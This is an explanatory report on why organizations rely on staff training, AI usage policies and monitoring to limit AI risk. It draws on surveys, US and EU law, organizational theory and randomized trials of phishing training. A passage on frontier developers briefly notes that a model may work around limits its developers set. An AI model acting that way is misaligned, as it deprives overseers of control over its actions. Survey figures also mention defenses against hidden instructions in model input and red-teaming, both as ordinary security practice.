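# Why organizations rely on training, policy and monitoring to control AI risk, and whether it works

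## What are training, policy and monitoring, and how can their effect be measured?

Organizations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) take steps to keep it from doing harm. Three measures are used almost everywhere: training staff, writing rules on how people may use AI, and monitoring what people and systems do with it. Risk managers call such measures controls, meaning that they should make a harmful event less likely or less damaging. There are many others, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) collected 831 proposed measures from 13 documents.

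### An ordinary case

Suppose an employee wants a summary of a long, confidential supplier contract before a meeting. She opens a public chatbot in her browser and is about to paste the file in.

Workers often put work information into AI tools. Harmonic Security, a security vendor, sampled a million prompts and 20,000 uploaded files from 300 AI tools between April and June 2025 and found sensitive information in 4.4% of the prompts and 22% of the files, according to Axios' *Workers are spilling secrets to chatbots* (2025). In a July 2026 survey of 500 US workers, 38% admitted to entering work information into a personal AI account that their employer does not control, according to KQ2's *Nearly 2 in 5 US workers have put company information*. Harmonic paid for the first study and a law firm paid for the second. Neither measured harm, and most of the uploads presumably caused none.

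Before the upload, the employer may have given her a course on which documents are confidential and which AI tools the firm has approved, and had her sign a policy that forbids putting such documents into public tools. If she knows that the firm monitors its network, she may hesitate. When she is about to upload the file, the course and policy help only if she remembers them and gives them more weight than the meeting in ten minutes. Monitoring software may register the upload as it happens, but software that only logs and raises alerts won't stop it. Afterwards, an alert lets the security team warn the supplier and ask the chatbot's provider to delete the file. The policy gives the firm grounds to reprimand her. If the course was good, it has taught her to admit the mistake quickly, though she will probably have to retake it.

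Politico's *Trump's acting cyber chief uploaded sensitive files* (January 2026) describes a case that involved training, policy and monitoring. In the summer of 2025, Madhu Gottumukkala put contracting documents into the public version of ChatGPT. He was then acting director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends US federal networks against hackers. The documents were not classified but were marked "for official use only". All federal officials receive training in handling sensitive documents. CISA's parent, the Department of Homeland Security, blocked ChatGPT for other employees at the time, but Gottumukkala had requested and received an exception. Sensors flagged the uploads, several times in the first week of August alone. Senior officials then reviewed the possible damage, but their conclusion is not public.

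The account comes from four unnamed officials, and CISA disputes the dates. Its spokeswoman said he last used ChatGPT in mid-July, under an authorized temporary exception. Senator Charles Grassley (2026) later wrote to ask him for any guidance or policy that had limited his use. If the officials are right, the documents reached OpenAI even though the staff training had taken place and the sensors worked.

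### What the three controls are

Security-awareness training means courses and exercises that teach staff to recognize and avoid security threats. Merritt, Hansche and colleagues (2024) describe the usual methods in *Building a Cybersecurity and Privacy Learning Program*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST. All staff take a recurring course, which may now cover the use of AI tools. Posters, newsletters and login-screen messages repeat the main points. Many employers also run simulated phishing, in which they send their own staff a fake malicious email to see who clicks. In embedded phishing training, a lesson appears as soon as someone clicks. Trials of this method supply much of the evidence on whether teaching staff works.

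"Training" can mean teaching employees, or it can mean using large amounts of data to adjust an AI model's internal numbers until the model performs as its engineers want. The two have little in common, so the terms used below are "staff training" and "model training".

A usage policy is a set of written rules on who may use which AI tools, for what and with which data. In the NIST guide, users must sign "rules of behavior" to get and keep access to a system. Monitoring in the broad sense includes network sensors like those at CISA. In output monitoring, which is narrower, people or software log and check what users ask an AI system and what the system produces or does.

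### Controls on people and safeguards in systems

Staff training and usage policies are administrative controls. They work by telling, teaching or supervising people, so they depend on what people do. A technical safeguard is part of a system and works whether or not anyone remembers a rule. The default block on ChatGPT was one. Another is the configuration that keeps queries and documents in DHSChat, the department's own chatbot, from leaving federal networks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative makes a similar distinction, putting technical and security controls in one category and governance and process controls in others.

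Administrative controls and technical safeguards are not always clearly separate. An administrator can switch off a technical safeguard, which is roughly what the exception at CISA amounted to. Monitoring sensors run automatically, but monitoring is an administrative control to the extent that a person has to read an alert and act on it. Software that blocks the upload automatically is a technical safeguard.

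It also matters whether a control prevents harm or detects it. Courses, rules and blocks are meant to stop a file from being uploaded, while an alert comes afterwards. Detection can still limit the damage, especially from an intruder who needs weeks to find what he wants. It helps less once a file has leaked, because an alert can't bring the file back. Politico notes that OpenAI can use material from the public version of ChatGPT to help answer other people's prompts.

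### Which risks are at issue

At ordinary firms and agencies, leaks like these are one of the main AI risks. Staff may also use AI tools to cause harm, such as by harassing a colleague or deceiving a customer. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, also make errors, such as deleting the wrong records.

Companies that develop the strongest models have all of these problems and some larger ones. Thieves may steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, and run it without the developer's restrictions. Customers may misuse the model, for example to carry out a cyberattack. The model itself may work around limits that its developers set.

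A frontier safety framework is a developer's published set of rules for assessing severe risks from its strongest models and for the safeguards those risks require. Companies began publishing these frameworks in September 2023, and twelve had done so by December 2025, according to the evaluation group METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller versions as US and EU compliance deadlines neared, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

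### From control to incident

An incident is an event that causes or nearly causes real harm, such as a breach or a leak. A failed test or a broken rule is not yet an incident. For any of the three controls to reduce incidents, four things have to happen in order:

1. The organization delivers the control.
2. People attend to it.
3. Their behavior changes.
4. Incidents become rarer or less damaging.

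Training and policy can fail at any step between their introduction and a fall in incidents. Staff may never open a policy, or may play a course without watching it. They may learn the lesson and pass the quiz, but still paste a contract into a chatbot. Even if their behavior improves, incidents may not fall if the leaks that matter come by another route, such as a stolen password.

Monitoring depends on the same four steps. The logs must cover the tools that staff actually use, but logs from approved tools miss shadow AI, the use of AI tools at work without the employer's approval. Someone must then read the alerts and act on them in time.

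Specialists in workplace learning have a similar ladder, the Kirkpatrick model, which Merritt and colleagues recommend to federal agencies. Its four levels for judging a course are reaction (whether people found it useful), learning (whether they acquired the knowledge), behavior (whether they apply it at work) and results (whether the organization gets what it wanted). The questionnaire for the first level is nicknamed the "smile sheet".

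Most studies use proxy outcomes, such as clicks on simulated phishing emails, quiz scores or completion rates, rather than measuring incidents. *A systematic review of current cybersecurity training methods* (Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg, 2023) found 89 papers that empirically tested some form of staff training. Knowledge was the most common outcome, measured in 32 papers. Another 27 measured behavior directly, but mostly by having participants pick out fake emails, links or websites. Attitudes (13) and intentions (11) came next. Incidents are not among the seven kinds of outcome the review lists.

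This matters more because the early links predict the later ones poorly. Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg (2024) pooled 69 studies and found a large effect on knowledge and attitudes but a small and uncertain one on behavior.

Organizations that evaluate their own programs have the same difficulty. *What Keeps People Secure is That They Met The Security Team* (2024) reports interviews with managers of security-awareness programs. All of them measured something, mainly engagement and click rates, but they seemed unsure whether these measurements helped.

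Incidents are rare, which is a reasonable excuse for all this. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (2024), a review of 18 studies that link security measures to what happened at real organizations, cites the insurer At-Bay, whose customers filed claims at a rate of 0.12%. At that rate, a trial with 1,000 firms would produce about one claim, far too few for any comparison. Clicks are much more common. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 192,840 simulated phishing emails from a single university, where staff clicked on 12.47% of them, or about 24,000.

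Outcomes closer to real harm also differ in whether they involve a loss. The academic studies in the 2024 review tend to count things like infected devices, which a security team may clean before the firm loses anything, while an insurance claim by definition involves a loss.

### Telling an effect from a coincidence

Suppose that a firm runs a course on AI tools and leaks fall by a third the next year. Perhaps the course worked. Perhaps the firm also bought an approved chatbot, and staff no longer needed the public ones. To find out, researchers need a control group: people who did not take the course but whom the researchers measure in the same way. (The "control" in "control group" has nothing to do with controls as risk managers use the word.)

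A control group helps only if its members resemble the people who took the course. Otherwise there may be confounding, meaning that a third factor affects both who takes the course and the outcome.

The university data show how misleading it can be to compare people who saw a lesson with people who didn't. Anyone who clicked on a simulated email saw a lesson immediately. These people clicked on the next email 20.04% of the time, against 9.25% for those who had not clicked and so saw no lesson. The lesson went only to people who had just fallen for an email, and many of them were always more likely to click, so the gap doesn't show that the lesson doubled the risk. Hydari and colleagues attribute most of the repeat clicking to such lasting differences between people, and estimate that the click and its lesson together cause between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points of it. The upper estimate is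 well over half of the raw gap, so the size of the effect remains quite uncertain even after careful statistical correction.

Comparisons between firms can mislead because firms, like employees, differ from each other. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* discusses a study of victims of ransomware, an attack in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. Of the victims that used multi-factor authentication, a login that asks for a second proof of identity, 69% paid the ransom, against 81% of those without it. Such a login has no obvious bearing on whether a firm can recover from an attack. The review's explanation is that firms with more mature security both adopt the login and recover more easily.

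A related problem arises when an organization introduces two controls together. Merritt and colleagues describe an organization that requires employees to take a course before they use AI and also to get a supervisor's approval. If the results are good, the organization still has to work out which control produced them.

Random assignment deals with confounding. If chance alone decides who takes the course, the two groups will have roughly similar proportions of careful and careless people, provided the groups are large. Any later difference between them then comes from the course or from luck, and statisticians can estimate how much difference luck would produce. Few studies have used random assignment. Of the 89 papers in the 2023 review by Prümmer and colleagues, 13 did, and 67 used much weaker designs, such as testing a single group before and after a course. None of the 18 studies in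 the 2024 review was a randomized trial, but the review argues that correlations are still a reliable guide when technical understanding supports them. That is reasonable for installing security updates, because engineers know how an update fixes a vulnerability, but less reassuring for a course, because it is unclear whether people will change what they do.

The size of an effect can be stated in absolute or relative terms. Suppose 1,000 employees take a course and 1,000 do not, and each later gets one simulated phishing email. In the group without the course, 100 people click (10%), and in the group with it, 80 do (8%). The absolute effect is the difference between the rates, 2 percentage points. The relative effect is that difference as a share of the 10% rate, or 20%. The same result can therefore be reported as "staff training cuts clicks by 20%" or "staff training prevents two clicks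 per hundred emails", and a vendor will usually prefer the first. If a single click is enough to let an attacker in, the 80 remaining clicks leave the firm about as exposed as before.

The relative and absolute differences in risk diverge more when events are rare. At-Bay's customers on Google's cloud email filed claims at a rate of 0.07%, compared with 0.14% for those on Microsoft's. That is half the risk, or 7 fewer claims per 10,000 firms. Whether this justifies switching depends on how much a claim costs, and on whether the difference came from the email service or from the kind of firm that chooses it.

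## Why do organizations choose the same three controls?

Organizations have far more than three controls to choose from. The MIT AI Risk Initiative collected 831 measures and sorted them into four categories. Operational processes, such as testing and incident response, account for 36% of the measures, governance and oversight for 30%, transparency and accountability for 21%, and technical and security controls for only 12%. The most common subcategories are testing and auditing (127 measures), risk management (125), data governance (57), monitoring after a model's release (50) and risk disclosure (44).

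Staff training, usage policies and monitoring are a small part of this list. The 50 monitoring measures are 6% of the total. Acceptable-use policies fall under access management, a subcategory of 23 measures (3%) that also includes identity checks on customers. Staff training has no subcategory. A program to teach employees about AI is one of 16 measures that the researchers could not classify, along with "avoiding hype" and "testimonies to policymakers". Together, the three controls make up about 9% of the list, or 16% if every data governance measure counts as a usage policy. Both figures are rough, because some training and policy measures are probably included in broad subcategories such as risk management.

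The people who write AI risk frameworks don't settle on these three controls, but their proposals are weak evidence of what organizations do. The MIT team warns that how often a measure comes up does not reflect how many organizations adopt it. Two long documents from the US and UK governments supplied 45% of the entries, and the 13 documents mostly address companies that develop or deploy the most capable models, rather than ordinary employers.

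### What employers report doing

Surveys are a better guide. IANS's *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026) reports a survey of 113 chief information security officers, the executives in charge of their organizations' security. IANS, which sells research and advice to such executives, ran the survey with the recruitment firm Artico Search.

| Control | Kind | Share of organizations |
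|---|---|---|
| Separate AI policy | Administrative | 66% |
| Register of approved AI tools | Administrative | 60% |
| Software that detects and blocks unapproved AI sites | Technical | 56% |
| Logging and monitoring of prompts | Monitoring | 31% |
| Regular review of device or network logs for AI use | Monitoring | 29% |
| Data-loss software set to flag AI-related leaks | Monitoring | 28% |
| Defenses against hidden instructions in a model's input | Technical | 19% |
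| Red-teaming (staged attacks) of AI systems | Testing | 16% |
| Filtering of AI outputs | Technical | 15% |

A policy is about twice as common as any form of monitoring. More than half of these organizations use technical safeguards to block unapproved AI sites, so the usual combination for AI looks more like a policy and blocking than a policy and monitoring.

ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security professionals, polled a much larger group. In its *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), 38% of respondents reported a formal, comprehensive AI policy, up from 28% in 2025 and 15% in 2024. Another 30% reported a limited policy, bringing the total to 68%, close to the IANS figure. A quarter had no active policy. A third of respondents said their organization trains all employees on AI, up from 22% a year earlier. In that earlier survey,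 reported in ISACA's *Digital trust pros say increased AI skills and knowledge needed*, 35% said their organization trained only people in IT-related jobs and 32% said it trained nobody.

Estimates of training are higher when the survey question is broader. The insurance broker Gallagher surveyed more than 1,200 businesses, and 62% said they had already given employees some AI training, according to Risk & Insurance's *AI Training Surges Across Organizations, but Governance Frameworks Lag Behind*. Much of this training may have little to do with risk. Gallagher reports that 47% of businesses currently offer training, and that they do so to help employees use AI tools. Such training does not necessarily cover which contracts employees should keep out of their prompts.

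An undated chart from Gallagher ranks measures that businesses take specifically to reduce AI risk, but it doesn't include monitoring. Policies or standards are at 54%, employee training and reskilling at 52%, and work on security vulnerabilities at 50%. All the measures fall between 43% and 56%, so the chart gives little evidence that businesses strongly prefer training and policy over the others.

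The IANS question about prompt logging is narrower and more informative than a question in a 2025 survey by the law firm White & Case, which seems to contradict the finding that monitoring lags. In that survey, 79% of respondents said they had controls to monitor AI and ensure that it was reliable and lawful. But the firm asked only the 159 respondents whose organizations already included AI in their risk management, and almost any control would justify a yes.

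The sponsors of these surveys all sell advice, courses or insurance to organizations that worry about AI, and people who answer such surveys probably care more about governance than those who ignore them, so the true figures may well be lower. Even so, the surveys support the modest conclusion that most organizations now have some AI policy, many offer some training, and a minority monitor what their staff do with AI.

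### Legal requirements

Since 1991, an organization convicted of a US federal crime has been able to get a lower fine if it had an effective compliance program, an internal system for preventing and detecting crime. Section 8B2.1 of the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025) lists the minimum requirements. The organization must set standards and procedures, train everyone from the board down, and monitor and audit for criminal conduct. It must also put senior people in charge, keep known wrongdoers out of positions of authority, let staff report crimes without fear of retaliation, discipline offenders, and respond properly to any crime it finds.

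The program can earn credit even though it failed to stop the crime that brought the organization to court, as long as the organization designed, implemented and enforced it reasonably. This makes sense, since otherwise no convicted organization could qualify, but it also directs attention to what a firm did rather than what the program achieved.

Judges rarely grant the reduction. *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (Grilli, Maass and Ray, 2022) reports that 11 of the 4,946 organizations sentenced from fiscal year 1992 through 2021 received it. Nearly 90% had no compliance program, so they could not get credit for one. Of the rest, only about one in fifty received any. On these numbers alone, the chance of a lighter sentence would give a firm little reason to build a program.

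A better reason to have a compliance program is that prosecutors weigh it when they decide whether to bring charges and what settlement to accept. A firm with a convincing program may therefore never reach sentencing, which would also help explain why so few sentenced firms had one. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024), prosecutors ask whether the program is well designed, whether the company applies it in good faith and with enough resources, and whether it works in practice. The criteria for design include policies, training programs, reporting lines and discipline.

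The department added questions about AI to this guidance in September 2024. Nicodemus reports in *Worries DOJ is dumping AI responsibilities on compliance departments in ECCP update* that the questions appeared to make compliance teams responsible for the safe use of AI at their firms. This matters for the choice of controls because a compliance department can write a policy and commission a course on its own authority, but usually needs engineers to change a system. The question in the White & Case survey also closely follows one of the department's new questions, a small sign that firms quickly start checking themselves against prosecutors' wording.

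Rules for particular industries require the same three controls. Under the Security Rule of HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, health-care providers and insurers must train their whole workforce in security, keep written policies and regularly review records of system activity. PCI DSS, the payment-card industry's security standard, requires firms that handle card data to train staff when they join and at least once a year, maintain a security policy, and log and monitor access. ISO 27001, an international standard for information security, and ISO 42001, its 2023 counterpart for AI, both include a policy, staff awareness and monitoring. The ISO standards are voluntary, but customers often insist on certification before they sign a contract.

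But the same rules also require technical safeguards. HIPAA requires access controls, PCI DSS requires encryption and multi-factor authentication, and 34 of the 93 reference controls in the 2022 edition of ISO 27001 are technological, while 8 concern people. The Sentencing Commission's definition of "standards and procedures" includes internal controls that can reduce crime, and these could be technical. Law therefore explains why firms have training, policies and monitoring much better than it explains why a firm would use only those three.

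Article 4 of the EU AI Act comes closer to favoring one control, training, because it concerns only what staff know. From 2 February 2025, it required providers and deployers of AI systems (roughly, the firms that supply them and the firms that use them) to ensure that their staff were sufficiently "AI literate". The duty is now weaker. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed abolishing it, but the European Parliament insisted on keeping a softer version, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The amended Act has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

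Firms must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate AI on their behalf, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. In the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lawmakers explain that a strict duty did not suit every kind of firm and was an extra burden, especially for small ones. According to Covington's *European Commission publishes Q&A on AI literacy*, national authorities were due to start enforcing Article 4, which contains the duty, on 3 August 2026. The softer wording had taken effect a week earlier.

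The old Article 4 required staff to know something, which is the second or third of the four steps from control to incident. A firm can meet the new version at the first step, because delivering a reasonable course counts as taking a measure, even if staff learn little from it.

### Imitation and legitimacy

Firms also copy each other even when no law requires it. In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell described three pressures that make organizations in the same field similar. Governments and powerful customers can force an organization to adopt a practice. When managers are unsure what works, they imitate organizations that seem successful. Professionals who took the same courses and belong to the same associations bring the same ideas to every employer.

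This account fits AI well. Few managers know which controls reduce AI incidents, because hardly anyone has measured their effect. In the IANS survey, 61% of organizations were aligning with NIST's AI risk framework, although it is voluntary. ISACA has more than 195,000 members and now offers credentials in AI audit, AI security management and AI risk. If many firms hire people who hold these credentials, their AI programs will probably look alike.

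The Sentencing Commission's guidelines encourage organizations to copy each other. An organization that fails to follow applicable industry practice has a weaker claim to an effective compliance program, and a small organization can meet the requirements partly by modeling its program on well-regarded ones at similar organizations. A cautious lawyer who reads these passages will advise a client to do at least as much as everyone else does, whether or not those controls work.

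John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that many formal structures exist because outsiders expect a proper organization to have them. Even an ineffective practice might therefore survive because it brings legitimacy, and with it customers, funding and protection from blame. If following the formal rules closely would get in the way of the work, managers can keep the rules on paper and let people work as before. Organizational researchers call this decoupling.

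There are hints of decoupling in the AI surveys. In ISACA's poll, 18% of respondents said their organization requires staff to disclose AI use in work products and enforces the rule, while another 20% said it has the rule but does not enforce it consistently. ISACA also reports that only 12% had a documented, regularly tested process for shutting down an AI system. In the IANS survey, 60% of organizations keep a register of approved AI tools, but only 23% periodically audit or recertify their AI inventory.

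A less cynical explanation is that these programs are new. An organization has to write a rule before it can enforce it, so a firm that published its AI policy in spring may not start enforcing it until autumn. If so, the gaps should shrink over the next few years. Under decoupling, they would persist because nobody who matters to the firm is asking for more. The polls so far can't show which explanation is right.

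### How a common practice becomes the legal standard

Legal pressure and imitation can reinforce each other. Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, developed her theory of "legal endogeneity" by studying US employment discrimination law. Congress banned employment discrimination in 1964 but did not make clear what employers had to do to comply. Employers responded with anti-discrimination policies, complaint procedures and special offices, which personnel managers and lawyers promoted as the proper way to obey the law. Over time, judges came to treat these measures as evidence of compliance, sometimes without asking whether they worked, so employers had in effect helped set the standard that courts applied to them.

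Edelman, Krieger and colleagues tested this in *When Organizations Rule* (2011) with 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999, and found that judges increasingly deferred to such structures over the period. In two 1998 cases, *Faragher* and *Ellerth*, the Supreme Court gave employers a defense against some claims of harassment by supervisors. The defense applies if the employer took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and the employee unreasonably failed to use the procedures provided. A policy and a complaint procedure are the obvious way to show reasonable care.

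The history of the Sentencing Guidelines looks similar at first. According to Grilli and colleagues, the idea of rewarding compliance programs came up in the Commission's hearings in the late 1980s. The Commission formed a working group of private defense attorneys, and manufacturers, the Chamber of Commerce and corporate lawyers testified about what makes such programs work. With this help from industry, the Commission turned a list of the elements of a successful program into the official criteria. Firms now lose credit if they ignore industry practice, so the criteria also shape what firms do.

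But the sentencing data don't show Edelman's last step, in which judges accept the forms as proof. If judges deferred easily, more than 11 organizations would have received credit in thirty years. Paperwork would not have helped many of those sentenced, since 58.3% of the organizations sentenced under the fine guidelines got a higher culpability score for being involved in the crime or tolerating it. Deference may happen earlier, in prosecutors' offices, where it is much harder to count.

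An AI policy costs little to write and might one day show that a firm took reasonable care. It is too early to know how courts will treat these policies, but that possibility may be enough for the firm's lawyers to want one.

### Controls that leave a record

Another explanation is that organizations prefer controls they can prove they have. The accounting scholar Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that the growth of auditing changes the organizations being audited. Auditors can rarely check the work itself, so they check the systems that are supposed to control it. Organizations then put their effort into systems that produce records.

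Training and policy are easy to document. A learning platform can report that 97% of staff finished a course, with names and dates, and a personnel department can produce signed copies of a policy. Organizations have no similar record of the times employees decided not to paste a contract into a chatbot.

Regulators encourage such records even when the law does not require them. Firms need no certificate, standard course or particular format to comply with Article 4 of the AI Act. But the Bundesnetzagentur, the German agency that oversees the Act, recommends on its *AI literacy* page that they document the type, content and length of each measure and who took part, so that they can prove at any time that they comply. It also recommends regularly evaluating whether the measures met their goals, though a list of participants is much easier to compile. Watnik (2023) similarly writes that compliance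 officers in health care must build a program that provides "credible evidence of meeting the standards".

Cyber insurers add to the demand for evidence. They usually have applicants fill in a security questionnaire, and they often ask whether the firm trains staff to recognize phishing, which it can answer by ticking a box. Insurers would learn more by asking whether staff behave differently after the training, but few applicants could answer.

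The same questionnaires also ask about multi-factor authentication, backups and intrusion detection software, which an auditor can check at least as easily as a training course. So the wish for a record doesn't by itself favor training over technical safeguards. It may, however, explain the kind of training that firms choose. A standard online course with a quiz produces better records than a security specialist who walks around the office talking to people, even if people learn more from the specialist.

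Lists of recommended measures have a similar bias. The MIT AI Risk Initiative acknowledges that its classification favors measurable, observable actions over conditions such as whether employees feel safe to speak up. "Safety-first culture" and "company risk culture" were among the 16 items left over, and an auditor would also have trouble assessing them.

### Cost and speed

IANS found that employees and business units adopted AI tools first, which left security teams "writing policies for technology already in use". Those teams can draft a policy in a few days, send it to all staff in a minute, and buy ready-made training courses from vendors. Technical controls take longer, partly because they need work specific to each system. Adrian Sanabria, an IANS adviser, notes that red-teaming an internal AI system takes a lot of custom work before the testing is useful.

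Training is more expensive than it looks. If 10,000 employees each spend half an hour on a course, the organization loses 5,000 working hours, or about two and a half years of one person's time. Those hours are spread across every department and nobody is billed for them, while a monitoring system is paid for from the security team's budget. This probably makes training easier to approve than equally expensive software.

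Policies and courses also disrupt work less than technical safeguards do. A block stops even an employee in a hurry, and she and her manager will complain. The Department of Homeland Security blocked ChatGPT, but a senior official who wanted the tool got an exception. A rule leaves the decision to the employee, which is convenient for the business but is also the rule's main weakness.

Monitoring has neither advantage. It requires software, people to read the alerts and, in many countries, talks with lawyers or staff representatives about privacy. Cost therefore explains why monitoring lags behind policy, the biggest irregularity in the surveys, better than imitation does, since a firm could also gain legitimacy from monitoring. The popularity of blocking fits the cost explanation too, because many firms already own web filters and can add AI sites to them.

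### The case that the choice is sensible

All the explanations so far suggest that firms adopt these controls for reasons other than whether they work. A simpler explanation is that the three controls might be the reasonable place to start.

Training, policy and monitoring can apply to many tools and situations. A web filter blocks only the sites on its list, but a rule against putting confidential documents into unapproved tools also covers tools released later. A rule can also depend on things that software can't easily judge, such as whether a supplier has agreed to share a contract. Some risks have no technical fix. A filter can't make an employee think critically about a chatbot's plausible answer, and software can't reliably tell whether a colleague wrote a memo with AI, so an employer that cares about either has to rely on training and rules.

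Firms also have a practical reason to start with a policy. They must decide which tools and data to allow before they can set up a block or know which alerts matter. This would explain why policies are more common than monitoring. IANS attributes the low figures for red-teaming and output filtering partly to immature technology, since prompt-based attacks are hard to detect and model outputs require new forms of monitoring. A security chief who starts with a policy and a course while the products improve is not doing so just for show.

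This defense is strong for policies and for risks that depend on human judgment, but weaker for document leaks. Software that looks for sensitive data leaving a network is much older than ChatGPT, yet only 28% of the organizations in the IANS survey use it to flag AI-related leaks. Technical difficulty is also not the only obstacle to testing, since 71% had not yet tested their AI systems with simulated attacks and 37% said that doing so was not currently a priority. Some of them may only use other companies' AI products and see little to test. Still, a firm held back only by immature tools would be more likely to call testing a priority it could not yet meet.

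### Observations that would separate the explanations

Several of these explanations are probably true at once, but they predict different things.

If law drives training, firms that come under a legal duty should train more than similar firms that don't. Researchers could use Article 4 to test this by following matched firms in the EU and the United States from before February 2025 until after July 2026. EU firms should have pulled ahead when the duty began and perhaps slackened when lawmakers softened it. ISACA's figure for all-staff training rose from 22% to 33% during this period, but the poll is worldwide, so the headline figure doesn't show whether training rose faster in Europe.

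If firms adopt a practice by imitation, their own risks should matter less to the decision as the practice spreads. Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker's *Institutional Sources of Change in the Formal Structure of Organizations* (1983) found this pattern in US cities' adoption of civil service rules between 1880 and 1935. Where states did not require the rules, early adopters tended to be cities whose circumstances gave them a reason to want the reform. Later, those circumstances no longer predicted much about which cities adopted the rules, which suggests that cities were adopting them because a modern city was supposed to have them. A similar test for AI would check whether early AI policies came from firms with a lot of sensitive data and later ones from firms of all kinds.

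Changing the required evidence would reveal which organizations choose controls for the sake of records. For example, an insurer might stop asking whether a firm trains its staff and instead ask how quickly employees report a suspicious email. A firm that trained mainly to satisfy the form would then have to redesign more of its course than one that already trained for results.

If firms choose controls because of cost or practical need, they will switch to a good technical safeguard when one becomes cheap. If they want legitimacy, they will buy the safeguard and keep the training course too. The 56% of firms that block AI sites are some evidence that firms use technical safeguards once they are easy to install. That counts against the idea that the controls are only for show, but we don't know whether those firms then dropped any other controls.

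The evidence so far best supports law and cost as explanations. Legal texts list the same three controls, and cost explains the order in which firms adopt them. The theories about legitimacy are supported by strong studies of other subjects, such as city governments and employment law, but the only evidence for them in AI is suggestive survey answers.

The best test of why firms choose a control would be how they react to good evidence that it does little. Firms that chose it to prevent incidents should change it or spend the money elsewhere, while those that chose it to satisfy a regulator, an insurer or their own lawyers have no reason to drop it. Researchers have tested staff training more rigorously than the other two controls, mainly with simulated phishing.

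## What have randomized trials of phishing training found?

Phishing training is well suited to randomized trials because an employer can send the same fake email to thousands of people, randomly choose who gets a lesson, and count the clicks. Five such trials, published between 2014 and 2025, covered about 53,000 participants at real employers. Two found no significant effect, two found some benefit, and one found that trained staff did slightly worse.

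### How embedded training works

An employer, usually with a vendor's software, runs embedded phishing training in five steps:

1. The security team picks a lure, the story that the fake email tells, such as a change to the vacation policy.
2. The team sets the email filters to let the message through and sends it to staff without warning.
3. The software records who clicks on the link. It may also record who types in a password and who reports the email as suspicious.
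4. Anyone who clicks lands on a web page that reveals the test and explains the warning signs. Nobody else sees the page.
5. A few weeks later, the team sends another email with a different lure.

Ponnurangam Kumaraguru and colleagues proposed the method in 2007 because they thought people learn best by doing and from immediate feedback. It is now routine, and the US health department, for example, recommends that medium and large health-care organizations run simulated phishing every month in addition to an annual course.

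A randomized trial changes only the fourth step. Everyone gets simulated phishing emails, but random assignment determines whether a person who clicks sees a lesson or something else. That alternative differs between trials and affects the results, because learning that you have been caught may itself make you more careful.

### The trial at UC San Diego Health

The largest and most careful trial, *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025), followed 19,789 full-time employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical center, through eight monthly campaigns of simulated phishing in 2023. It randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups of about 3,950. Employees in the control group who clicked saw a "page not found" error, while those in the other four groups saw a lesson. The lesson was either static (a page of tips) or interactive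 (questions about an example email), and either generic or based on the email the person had just fallen for. Within each group, employees received the ten lures in different orders, so that a run of easy emails would not be mistaken for learning.

On average across the ten lures, just under 14% of the control group clicked, compared with about 12% of the trained groups. The difference was 1.7 percentage points, or about one fewer click for every 59 emails.

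The researchers' main statistical model, which adjusts for differences such as the lure and the month, gives an odds ratio of 0.905. The odds of clicking are the chance of clicking divided by the chance of not clicking. An odds ratio divides one group's odds by another's, so 0.905 means that trained staff had 9.5% lower odds of clicking. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data, runs from 0.863 to 0.950. It excludes 1, the value that would mean no difference, so the benefit is probably real.

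This figure is an average over everyone in the trained groups, including people who had never seen a lesson because they had not yet clicked on anything. The effect on people who did see one may be larger. But the average reflects what an employer gets from the training, since this method teaches only people who click. In a typical campaign at the medical center, about 10% of staff clicked, so the other 90% got no lesson.

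The choice of lure mattered far more than the training. Overall click rates ran from 1.8% for a fake Outlook password reset to 30.8% for a change to the vacation policy. Six of the lures show how the trained groups compared with the control group:

| Lure | Control group | Trained groups (lowest to highest) |
|---|---|---|
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Enrollment for benefits | 9.0% | 6.7–7.0% |
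| Building evacuation plan | 11.7% | 8.3–9.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 26.9–27.4% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

Training cut clicks on the login lure by about two thirds, but few people fell for that lure even without training. It made no visible difference on the vacation lure. A security team that sent the vacation email in January and the password email in December could report a 94% fall in clicks even if nobody had learned anything.

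In the first month, 9.7% of staff failed the test, and by the eighth month, 56% had failed at least once. Only 3.5% failed four or more times, and one person failed all eight. Hundreds of people avoided seven emails in a row and then clicked on the last. So the problem isn't limited to a few careless people whom an employer could single out for extra lessons, although some people do click much more than others.

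### Hardly anyone reads the lesson

The effect was small partly because most people closed the page without finishing the training. More than half of the training sessions at UC San Diego Health ended within 10 seconds. Depending on the type of lesson, people closed between 37% and 51% of sessions immediately, although browsers that block scripts may account for some of these. People completed only 24% of sessions, where completing one meant clicking a button at the end of the material.

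People completed 23% of their first lessons and 24% of later ones, so boredom from repetition doesn't seem to explain why so few were completed. They were at work, had other things to do, and had not asked for a lesson.

People who finished an interactive lesson later had 19% lower odds of clicking a phishing link than people who were given such lessons but never finished one. But among people given static pages, each additional lesson completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of clicking.

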